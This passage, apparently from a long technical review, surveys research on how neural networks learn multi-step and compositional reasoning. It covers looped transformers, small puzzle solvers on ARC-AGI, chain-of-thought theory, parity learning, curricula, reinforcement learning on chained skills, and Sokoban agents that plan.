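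But better scores don't show that each loop carries out a step. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined Huginn on arithmetic and found little evidence of a chain of intermediate results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it relied on loops alone.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the method may partly explain the result. Lu and colleagues used the logit lens but did not train decoders, and in the cycle task the lens often missed steps that a decoder could find. Huginn's training could also explain the result, because ordinary text lacks the cycle task's correct intermediate point for every hop and its chains of every length.

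### Small recursive puzzle solvers

In 2025, two very small networks attracted attention for their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. One was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, which has 27 million parameters. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the first version of the benchmark and credited HRM's brain-inspired design, in which a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns.

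ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, analysed HRM independently in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the benchmark's first version and 2% on those from the harder second version. ARC Prize then changed one component at a time and tested each variant on the public puzzles. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points.

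An outer loop, which feeds the network's output back in for refinement, helped much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the original score. Most of this benefit came from training with refinement, and less from extra passes at test time. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both used one pass at test time. In the chain experiments, by contrast, the networks needed extra loops at test time to go beyond their training.

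HRM also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was later tested on, though not on their test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. When HRM answers, it receives a puzzle's identification number and a grid, but not the examples. It has to use the rule it learned for that number, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was not in its training. Its score is therefore mostly evidence that a small network can learn many separate rules from a few examples each, and only weak evidence about whether it can combine known rules in new ways.

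Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has only about 7 million parameters and replaces the two-module design with one network that repeatedly updates both a draft answer and a separate internal state. According to ARC Prize, the model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, point out that the original results did not separate the effect of the recursive design from the effects of extra computation at test time and built-in knowledge of the tasks.

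## What gradient descent can learn with and without intermediate steps

A network may be able to represent a solution that training rarely finds, as with the ordinary 32-layer network on the cycle task. Theorists therefore study which problems a network could solve with some choice of weights separately from whether gradient descent can find those weights. Intermediate steps help networks both represent solutions and learn them, for different reasons.

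### What written steps make possible

If a transformer has to answer immediately, its fixed number of layers limits what it can compute. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results tend to place such transformers in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

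Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer that writes t intermediate steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In constructions of this kind, each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer then uses attention to find the symbol at the machine's current position, which it needs to compute the next step.

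The benefit of intermediate steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where about log n steps would help. With about n steps, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and updates a state after each. About n² steps are enough to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. With any polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

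The constructions assume an idealised form of attention, a slightly non-standard layer design, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result with weights that take only three values, but the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time. In all these proofs, the theorist chooses the weights, so the proofs don't show whether training would find them.

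### Why parity gives no partial credit

Parity is the standard example of a problem that is easy to represent and hard to learn. The input is a list of d bits, and the answer is whether the bits in a hidden set of k positions have an odd sum. The learner must work out which positions count from example inputs and their answers.

Suppose there are four bits and the hidden set is {1, 2, 4}. The table shows how well different guesses about the set would do on the 16 possible inputs.

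| Guessed set | Wrong when | Right answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | the four bits have an odd sum | 8 |
| {1, 2} | bit 4 is 1 | 8 |
| {1, 2, 3} | bits 3 and 4 differ | 8 |
| {1, 2, 4} | never | 16 |

The guess {1, 2} scores no better than {3}, even though {1, 2} nearly matches the hidden set and {3} shares nothing with it. Any two different sets give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, because their answers differ when the bits in only one of the sets have an odd sum. The score therefore stays at chance until the whole set is right, so a learner can't improve its guess one position at a time.

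Gradient descent has the same problem. Write the answers as +1 and −1, and let g(x) be how much the network's output on input x changes when one weight increases slightly. With squared error, the hidden set S affects the gradient for that weight only through the average of g(x) multiplied by the correct answer. Since the answers for different sets are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages can't add up to more than the average of g². If there are M possible sets, then

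average over S of (signal from S)² ≤ (average of g²) / M.

With 64 bits, of which 32 count, M is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The signal is typically about a billionth the size of g, so small errors in the gradient can hide it.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended an earlier proof of this difficulty to training on a finite number of examples. The proof allows small errors in the gradient, chosen in the worst possible way, so it does not directly describe ordinary rounding errors. It also assumes that the learner uses only gradients averaged over the examples. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the hidden set from about d examples in about d³ operations, so the data contains enough information, but averaging makes it very hard to extract.

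### Labels for the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if the training data also includes the right intermediate results. Suppose the parity depends on k = 8 positions. One can label the parity of each of four pairs, then combine the four results into two, and the two into one. This gives seven small problems, or k − 1 in general, each the parity of two earlier values. A running total would also divide the problem into two-bit steps, but pairing gives a tree with only log₂ k levels.

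Finding only one of the two positions in a two-bit parity still doesn't help predict the label, but there are only 2,016 ways to choose two positions out of 64, so the gradient is no longer divided among an astronomical number of possibilities. Over 100,000 examples, the parity of the right pair matches the label every time, while the parity of a wrong pair of input bits matches it about half the time, within a fraction of a percentage point. Because of this difference, the gradient can increase attention to the two correct positions.

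Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, were the first to prove that intermediate labels can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. They proved this for recurrent networks and extended the result to every function in P. The extension requires a label for every gate in a circuit that computes the function, so someone must already know how to compute it.

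Another experiment used transformers the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. With 32 input bits, 16 of which determined the answer, a transformer trained only on final answers had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. A transformer also trained on intermediate labels learned the task easily.

Most of these methods use teacher forcing: during training, the network receives the correct earlier steps as input, even if it would have got them wrong. At test time it relies on its own steps. Wies and colleagues proved that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. For example, with 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

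Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity of k bits in a single gradient update with teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, it needs log₂ k updates and a filter that stops the chain when an earlier level gives uninformative results. They compared four versions of this transformer on 64-bit inputs. The version trained only on final answers failed completely. The version with intermediate labels but neither teacher forcing nor the filter also failed, because its early errors spread to later steps. The version with teacher forcing and the version with the filter both solved the problem.

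A single update is enough partly because Kim and Suzuki built much of the solution into the network. Its attention depends only on position, and a fixed function already turns the average of two values into their parity. Training only has to find the right positions. The proofs explain why the intermediate labels help, but they can't be used to predict how quickly a language model would learn.

### Composing hidden permutations

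A shallow network can represent parity, so parity does not show how training could build up a deep chain of lookups. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task that probably does require depth. A permutation sends each of N items to a different place. The network receives k permutations, σ₁ to σ_k, and a starting item x. It has to alternate them with k hidden permutations, π₁ to π_k, which stay the same throughout training:

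answer = σ_k(π_k(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …)).

This resembles a question that needs facts from both the prompt and memory. If a prompt includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a model can infer when John plays only if it has already learned that quarterbacks play football.

Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution exactly, but that a large class of methods can't learn it efficiently from final answers. These methods, called statistical-query learners, use only averages over the data, such as how often a certain guess is right, and each average may be slightly off. Gradient descent roughly fits this description because it averages over many examples.

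Any such learner needs either N^Ω(k) queries or averages accurate to within N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) grows at least in proportion to k. More accurate averages require more examples, so a learner with only polynomial computing time needs N^Ω(k) examples. This bound is less rigorous than the bound on queries because it relies on a standard rule of thumb about sampling error. In principle, about Nk examples contain enough information, ignoring logarithmic factors.

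Partial knowledge helps slightly more here than in parity, but the benefit soon becomes negligible. A guess that gets two of ten items right in each hidden permutation agrees with the correct result 20% of the time after one hop, compared with 10% by chance. Each further hop divides this advantage by nine, because the input permutations scatter the items at random. After eight hops, the advantage is about one in 50 million.

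A curriculum that doubles the number of hops avoids this problem. Training starts with single hops, then moves to two, four, eight and so on, with questions that start at any point in the chain. If one layer has learned where four hops lead from every starting point, the next layer can find the result of eight hops with one lookup. It finds the position reached after four hops and copies the four-hop result already stored there.

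Each stage therefore trains one new layer to attend to the right positions, and sixteen hops take five stages. The networks that Yao and colleagues examined instead performed the hops one after another in successive layers. Wang and colleagues proved that the number of examples the doubling curriculum needs is polynomial in N and k. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their guarantee requires at least k⁴N⁶ examples, or about a billion for sixteen hops and five items.

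They also proved that training on a mixture of all these lengths works without separate stages. The layers still learn in order, because the later layers receive almost no useful signal until the layers below them have learned something. In an experiment with an ordinary transformer, training on a mixture of one-, two- and four-hop questions succeeded, while training on four-hop questions alone failed. This result is more encouraging than Yao and colleagues' experiment, where mixing helped only modestly.

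The guarantees apply to a simplified transformer with only attention layers. Wang and colleagues fixed in advance what each layer copies, so training only had to determine where each layer attends and how to read out the answer. They also chose training stages that match how this network combines its results. For most real problems, nobody knows the right sequence of easier problems so precisely.

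### The globality barrier

Parity and hidden permutations are hard to learn because the learner doesn't know which of many possible functions produced the answers. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a similar difficulty for tasks where the rule never changes. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that one has to consider together to learn anything useful about the answer, given how often each token appears in the input.

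The main example uses 2n points that form either one large cycle or two cycles of n points each. The input lists the links in random order, and the network has to predict whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A GPT-2-style transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

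In a random graph with 24 points, a transformer got over 80% right after about 2,000 training steps. But well-connected points are more likely to have a path between them, and Abbe and colleagues found evidence that the network was using such shortcuts. The cycle task removes them because every point has the same number of links.

They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. Their experiments fit this conjecture, but they proved only that learning fails in one variant of the cycle task, for transformers with random starting weights and attention in both directions.

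Giving a transformer a scratchpad, or space for intermediate text, does not solve the problem by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to transformers with a scratchpad when training gives no direct guidance on what to write there. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that some choice of weights would use such a scratchpad to solve the cycle task, since the task is in P, but training on final answers does not find those weights. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows that in other settings, rewards for correct final answers can be enough to teach the steps, if each correct step makes success more likely.

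A scratchpad with supervised steps can overcome the barrier if each step depends on only a few tokens. But a network trained this way may still fail on longer problems, for example if it learns to look for information at fixed distances in the text. Abbe and colleagues therefore designed an inductive scratchpad, where the network computes each new state from only the question and the previous state. For parity, the state could be the current position and the running total, and each step would then need only one more bit from the question.

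After training on parities of up to 30 bits, this method worked on 50 to 55 bits. On addition problems, it generalized from 10 digits to 18 with one input format and from 4 to 26 with another. These are large gains, but they depend on how the numbers are written and on the designer knowing how to divide the task into repeated steps.

### When an untrained inference appears

Training on every separate fact may not determine how the facts combine. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) studies when a network that has learned how A relates to B and how B relates to C can infer how A relates to C. Each entity has a position in space, and each relation is a movement between positions. Training adjusts the positions and movements until they fit the known facts.

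Suppose a network is trained on facts about street corners, where relation x means one block east, y means one block north, and z means the diagonal move that combines them. The names are arbitrary, so the network has to learn that z = x + y. If the training facts never include both a diagonal move and a path of east and north moves between the same two corners, the network can fit every fact with the wrong rule for z. Further training on the same facts can't correct this, because the error is already zero.

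If the facts do determine the rule, the error shrinks over time according to

error(t) = Σ cₘ e^(−λₘt/τ).

Each term is one combination of positions and movements. The number λₘ measures how strongly the training facts constrain that combination, cₘ depends on the starting weights, and τ sets the overall timescale. The more strongly a combination is constrained, the faster it settles. In an experiment with 16 rules, the typical time before a rule worked on new cases ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 epochs in one-layer networks. The theory predicted these times almost exactly.

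One new fact can also make many inferences possible at once. In the street example, a single diagonal between the ends of a known path determines z everywhere. Rydel tested this by adding one such fact after the networks had stopped improving. After another 2,000 epochs, accuracy on unseen diagonals was 77% in one-layer networks and 100% in deeper ones, compared with at most 11% without the new fact.

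In another experiment, one fact joined two groups of entities that the network had learned separately. The network learned to answer nearly all of 80 new questions about pairs from different groups, although one-layer networks typically needed about 24,000 epochs to get 72 right. The new fact made the inferences possible immediately, but the network still had to adjust its positions. In most runs, this adjustment made the network temporarily forget at least one of its original facts.

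This account gives a clear reason why the same kind of inference can appear gradually, suddenly or never. It also resembles the connected-support condition, where one extra training task can determine how two groups of modules fit together. But Rydel's networks are linear and their relations combine by addition. He did not test the theory on ordinary transformers or on relations such as "spouse" and "performer".

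### A curriculum inside the prompt

A curriculum can also appear within a single prompt. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a calculation with two hidden numbers, a and b. The models had to find the remainder when b^(a^x) is divided by 59. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the first step gives 2³ = 8, and the second gives 6⁸, which leaves a remainder of 4.

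In the curriculum version, a prompt might contain ten examples of a^x, ten of b^x, and then four of the full calculation. The comparison network also trained on simple and full calculations, but never in the same prompt. Lee and colleagues then tested both networks on pairs of a and b that had not appeared together in training.

The curriculum network could often solve the full calculation without any examples of it in the prompt. The comparison network needed examples and made more errors even with them. Lee and colleagues could also read the intermediate values from the curriculum network's middle layers, but much less clearly from the comparison network's.

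In a further test, the curriculum network was given simple examples for one pair of numbers and then asked about a different pair. It failed, which is good evidence that it was using what it had learned from the simple examples. But when training prompts contained only four examples of each simple calculation and sixteen of the full one, the network partly recovered after seeing examples of the new pair. It had learned to combine the steps when it had no other information and to rely more on direct examples when there were many.

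These eight-layer networks were trained on one family of calculations, with two random selections of the data. Their training also used 200 million sequences, so the experiment does not show that putting simple examples first would teach an existing language model to combine them.

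## Reinforcement learning that chains known skills

Labels for intermediate steps are expensive, but a program can often check a final answer. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning that rewards a language model only for getting that answer right. The model writes out its reasoning, but the reward doesn't show which step went wrong.

### Practising chains of two functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that transform a text string, for example by reordering it or removing characters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16", so that neither the names nor a model's earlier training would reveal what the functions do.

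Yuan and colleagues first taught each function separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model received a function's definition and wrote out solutions. They then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definition removed, so it had to remember what each function's name meant. Researchers call this method rejection fine-tuning.

They then divided the functions into two groups. Reinforcement learning used problems built from the first group, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded only the correct final string. The tests chained functions from the second group, which the model had practised only one at a time.

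| Second stage of training | Chains of two | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on chains of two | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on chains of two functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on those functions to about 90% but barely helped with chains.

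Accuracy still fell quickly with length, from 64% on chains of two functions to 27% on chains of three. If the model got each function right with the same probability in every position, 64% on chains of two would mean 80% per function and 51% on chains of three.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also makes unsuccessful answers less likely. Comparing the two does not rule out that a model could learn to chain functions from a teacher's worked examples.

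Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Without reinforcement learning on chains, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its answers, for example by working out only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than 35%. After this training, it ignored the composition in none of its answers, and its most common error was a mistake within a single function.

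These errors could also mean that the first stage of training taught Llama to stop after one function, since that stage consisted entirely of single functions. Llama had almost certainly seen nested functions in ordinary code before then, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability it already had. Researchers could check this by testing Llama on chains before the first stage, with the function definitions in the prompt.

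The benefit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. This is surprising because a string problem specifies the order of the steps, while a Countdown player has to choose them. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% when the string problems included chains, but only to about 20% when they did not. A model that could chain string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely. The gain was much smaller on four-number puzzles, where the best model scored about 6%.

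*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure to combine mathematical skills. After reinforcement learning on two isolated skills, models often scored above 69% on each but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to training that never rewarded combining the skills.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks carries over to the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. If so, an agent that uses software tools would need to practise complete workflows as well as single calls to a database or calendar. In related work, *Composition-RL* (2026) composes training prompts whose answers a program can check.

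### Worked examples of chains

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning on composed problems did not help. They used arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Each prompt gave the numbers 0 to 10 new arbitrary names, so the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic.

In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of operations to a given number. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number. A composed problem joins several of these and uses the answer to one part in the next.

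Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained two versions of a model on worked solutions to single problems of two to five steps. One version was also trained on worked solutions to two-part composed problems. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on composed problems with three to five parts. The version trained on two-part examples improved substantially, but the other did not improve, even though it had learned to solve the separate parts.

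| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Task | String functions | Arithmetic modulo 11 |
| Chains in the supervised data | None | None, or two parts |
| Chains in reinforcement learning | Two functions | Three to five parts |

These differences make it hard to tell why the results disagree. The larger model's original training may have included more relevant data. The length of the first chains could matter just as much, because it affects how often a model receives a reward.

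Both experiments used GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. If every answer fails, the model learns nothing useful from the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues generated eight answers per problem. If each answer has a 15% chance of being right, at least one of the eight will be right 73% of the time, compared with only 8% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

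Yuan and colleagues started with the shortest possible chains. Their model probably solved some of these from the beginning, since it already solved about 5% of the harder three-function problems before this training. In *Select and Improve*, the model trained without composed examples had to start with problems of at least three parts, where sound solutions were probably much rarer.

The arithmetic model could still earn rewards by luck. There are only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time, while a random guess at a string is almost never right. The model's rewards may therefore have contained little information about how to connect the parts.

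Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same model and task while varying the supervised examples and the length of the first chains in reinforcement learning. They would also need to match starting success rates, perhaps by giving easier functions to the model trained without composed examples. If rare rewards are the obstacle, that model should learn once it succeeds as often as the other. If a model must first see worked compositions, it should fail to learn even from two-part problems that it sometimes gets right.

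*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) provides some evidence that rare rewards matter. On chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice as much training. Supervised training on compositions brought accuracy to about 40%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%. With only functions that preserve the string's length, those two scores were about 48% and 61%. But the supervised stage both supplied examples and raised the starting success rate, so this experiment doesn't show which mattered.

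*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) comes closer to the necessary comparison because it varies how both stages of training use single functions and chains. It finds that reinforcement learning can extract single functions from worked chains. Models trained this way were as accurate on single functions as models taught those functions directly. Its theory also predicts success on new combinations only if training has shown how the relevant modules connect, a condition similar to connected support.

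Some composed examples may be of little use. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* examines models that write programs from 119 basic operations, a task on which the original model had no success. The models learned to compose operations during supervised training, but only from examples that required composition. If a shorter program could produce the same result, a model could learn that program instead. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar problem with equivalent sequences of functions.

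### The task-advantage ratio

A reward for the final answer can make a correct step less likely if the model is bad at the steps that follow. Barzilai and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model that already has a fixed set of skills. Training changes only how often the model chooses each skill at each point in the chain. They define the task-advantage ratio of a choice as

ρ = P(final success | the step is chosen) / P(final success | the step is not chosen).

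The expected change in the model's preference for the step is proportional to the product of 1 − 1/ρ and terms that are never negative. Training therefore strengthens this preference when ρ is above 1 and weakens it when ρ is below 1.

In their example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two digits after it. Writing 1 then 1 always earns the reward. Writing 2 then 2 earns it only if the prompt is 1, and mixed answers never do. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it earns the reward with probability p, because the second digit also has to be 1. If its first digit is 2, it earns the reward with probability (1 − p)/2.

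| Initial chance of writing 1 | Success after a first 1 | Success after a first 2 | ρ for writing 1 | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 50% |

The outcome depends on whether p is above or below 1/3. Below 1/3, training settles on writing 2 twice, which works half the time, even though writing 1 twice would always succeed. The correct first step has a low ratio because the model rarely follows it with the correct second step, and more training makes this worse.

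Barzilai and colleagues also proved a positive result. Suppose that, as long as no correct step becomes rarer than it was at the start, every correct step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong step has a ratio below 1. The number of training iterations needed is then at most proportional to

(1 + 1/α) S² log(S/m) / m².

S is the number of steps, and m is the smaller of the allowed final error rate and the lowest initial probability of a correct step. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by four. Halving the lowest initial probability of a correct step can also multiply it by four.

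The advantage α stays large if a wrong step greatly reduces the chance of success. For example, if a model has a 25% chance of recovering from each wrong step, α is at least 3, however long the chain is. In parity, where a nearly correct set of positions is no better than a bad one, α can be as small as 1/2^(d−1) for d bits, or about 1/500,000 for 20 bits.

However, the quadratic bound does not count the failed attempts made while searching for successful answers. The procedure in the proof generates answers to each prompt until one succeeds, and trains only on that one. If the model starts with a 50% chance of choosing each correct step and a 25% chance of recovering from each error, it completes a 20-step chain only about once in 12,000 attempts. Each iteration then takes a lot of computation, which is a good reason to start with short chains.

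Barzilai and colleagues show when reinforcement learning can find the right arrangement of existing skills, but their model also assumes that those skills are fixed, so it doesn't cover learning a new skill or improving an old one.

### Which chains are hardest to learn

In the string experiments, a harder problem simply has more functions. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated the length of a solution from its structure. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Each answer earned a reward of 0.1 for the correct format and another 0.9 if it reached the target.

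The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles produces far more additions than divisions, so the puzzles in this study were made by choosing the form of each solution first and then finding numbers to fit it. This meant that a model could not score well by learning only the common forms.

The models also learned to solve longer puzzles. They found a correct answer within 32 attempts on 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of puzzles with six. These scores are generous, since a puzzle counted as solved even if the other 31 attempts were wrong.

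To test new structures at familiar lengths, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with all its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the right puzzle, even when given many more attempts. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model to recognise when to use patterns it could already write.

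The structure of a solution strongly affected the model's reliability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a model used each type of four-number expression with division as its main operation.

| Numbers on each side of the main division | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 91% |
| Three and one | 77% | 83% |
| One and three | 61% | 80% |

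Balanced expressions are easier because they divide the puzzle into two small problems. An expression such as A/(B − C/D) is harder because the model has to write the first division before it has written the complicated part that follows. Park and colleagues call this a look-ahead bottleneck. Their experiment with a notation that puts operators before numbers supports this explanation. But when subtraction was the main operation, the largest model did slightly better with the complicated part on the right (86%) than on the left (84%).

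Park and colleagues also found signs of this bottleneck in a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. Proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35% of the system's supervised data, but only 29% of its answers to the same problems after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence, because they had to use the supervised data as a substitute for the system's behaviour before reinforcement learning.

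### New skills or better use of old ones

A model that gets better at multi-step problems may only be using its existing abilities more reliably. The best-known argument for this view is based on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Barzilai and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often improved pass@k only when k was small, and that the original model often did better when k was large.

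A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training could raise its first-attempt success rate to 60% just by making that existing solution more common. The training might also make other useful solutions rarer, which would explain why the original model can outperform the trained one when both get enough attempts.

The main experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues supports this view. They taught one version of the arithmetic model with solutions that worked forwards through the operations, a second with solutions that worked backwards, and a third with a random mixture of both. All three learned from problems of two to five steps, and the table gives their scores on problems of six to nine steps.

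| Methods in the supervised solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Forward reasoning suits evaluation problems, and backward reasoning suits inversion problems. The version with both methods quickly learned which to use. The version with only forward reasoning did not learn backward reasoning through reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on inversion problems stayed at about 11%, close to the 9% expected from guessing.

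But training also made existing methods work on longer problems. The backwards-only version improved from 39% to 96% on inversion problems of six to nine steps. This improvement goes beyond choosing between methods, but it can reasonably be called "sharpening" if the term includes carrying out a known method more accurately.

Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' result may depend on the choice of problems. If a model can already solve most problems in a few attempts, training is unlikely to teach it anything new. With more attempts, the original model caught up with the trained one on chains of one or two string functions but fell further behind on harder chains. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

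This is evidence of a large improvement, but it cannot show that the solutions were completely new. If a model solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100, the trained model's advantage is only 1 percentage point with one attempt but about 90 points with 1,024. The original model would catch up only with far more attempts. Yuan and colleagues chose about 1,000 attempts as a practical limit because almost any model could eventually solve every problem by chance. By that standard, a skill can be new in practice even if the original model had a tiny chance of showing it.

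*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) uses a transformer trained from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so researchers can inspect its earlier training and every step of its answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance at first, but then progress stopped. Together with the known training history, these results make it less likely that the gains from reinforcement learning came from similar solutions hidden in the training data.

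There is considerably better evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models new combinations of skills than that it teaches them new basic methods. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a Qwen3-4B model that learned to write simulation programs when it was rewarded only for programs that passed every test. Its success rate jumped after about 200 training steps, and it could then combine skills in ways that had almost never worked before. But it still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as predicting perfectly periodic trajectories.

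## Sokoban and chess networks that look ahead

In the string and Countdown experiments, the model writes out its steps, so anyone can read its plan. A network that plays a board game outputs only its next move, so any planning happens in its internal activity. Researchers have to determine whether the network is planning or using a rule that picks good moves directly from the current position.

The puzzle game Sokoban is a common test of planning. The player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares, but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so if that corner isn't a target, the level is lost. Other mistakes are harder to see. Always pushing a box to the nearest target, for example, may block the only path for another box. Habits like this fail on many levels, so a player has to consider later pushes before making the first one.

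### A network without a built-in planner

Programs that plan usually use a model of the game to work out where different moves would lead. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban without such a model or a planning algorithm. The network receives a picture of the board and chooses one of four directions to move. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step.

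The network runs its three layers three times before each move, much as a looped transformer reuses its layers. Its internal activity has the same grid layout as the board and carries over from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training on 900,000 generated levels, the network solved 99% of new levels.

Because a high score alone doesn't show that a network plans, Guez and colleagues tested whether the trained network played better after standing still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change during this time, so a fixed rule for choosing moves would gain nothing, but a planner could improve its plan before making a push it can't undo. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

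This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Information may need several passes to travel across the board, so waiting could help even a network that never considers future moves.

### Pacing before the first push

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels with long solutions. When the network ran without the extra steps on levels it needed them to solve, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

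The network also gains extra time to compute on its own, by sometimes walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. It does this even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

Several experiments suggest that the pacing gives the network time to compute. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the network made the same moves as after the original cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than walking. Waiting replaced much of the pacing, and the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

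### Reading and editing the plan

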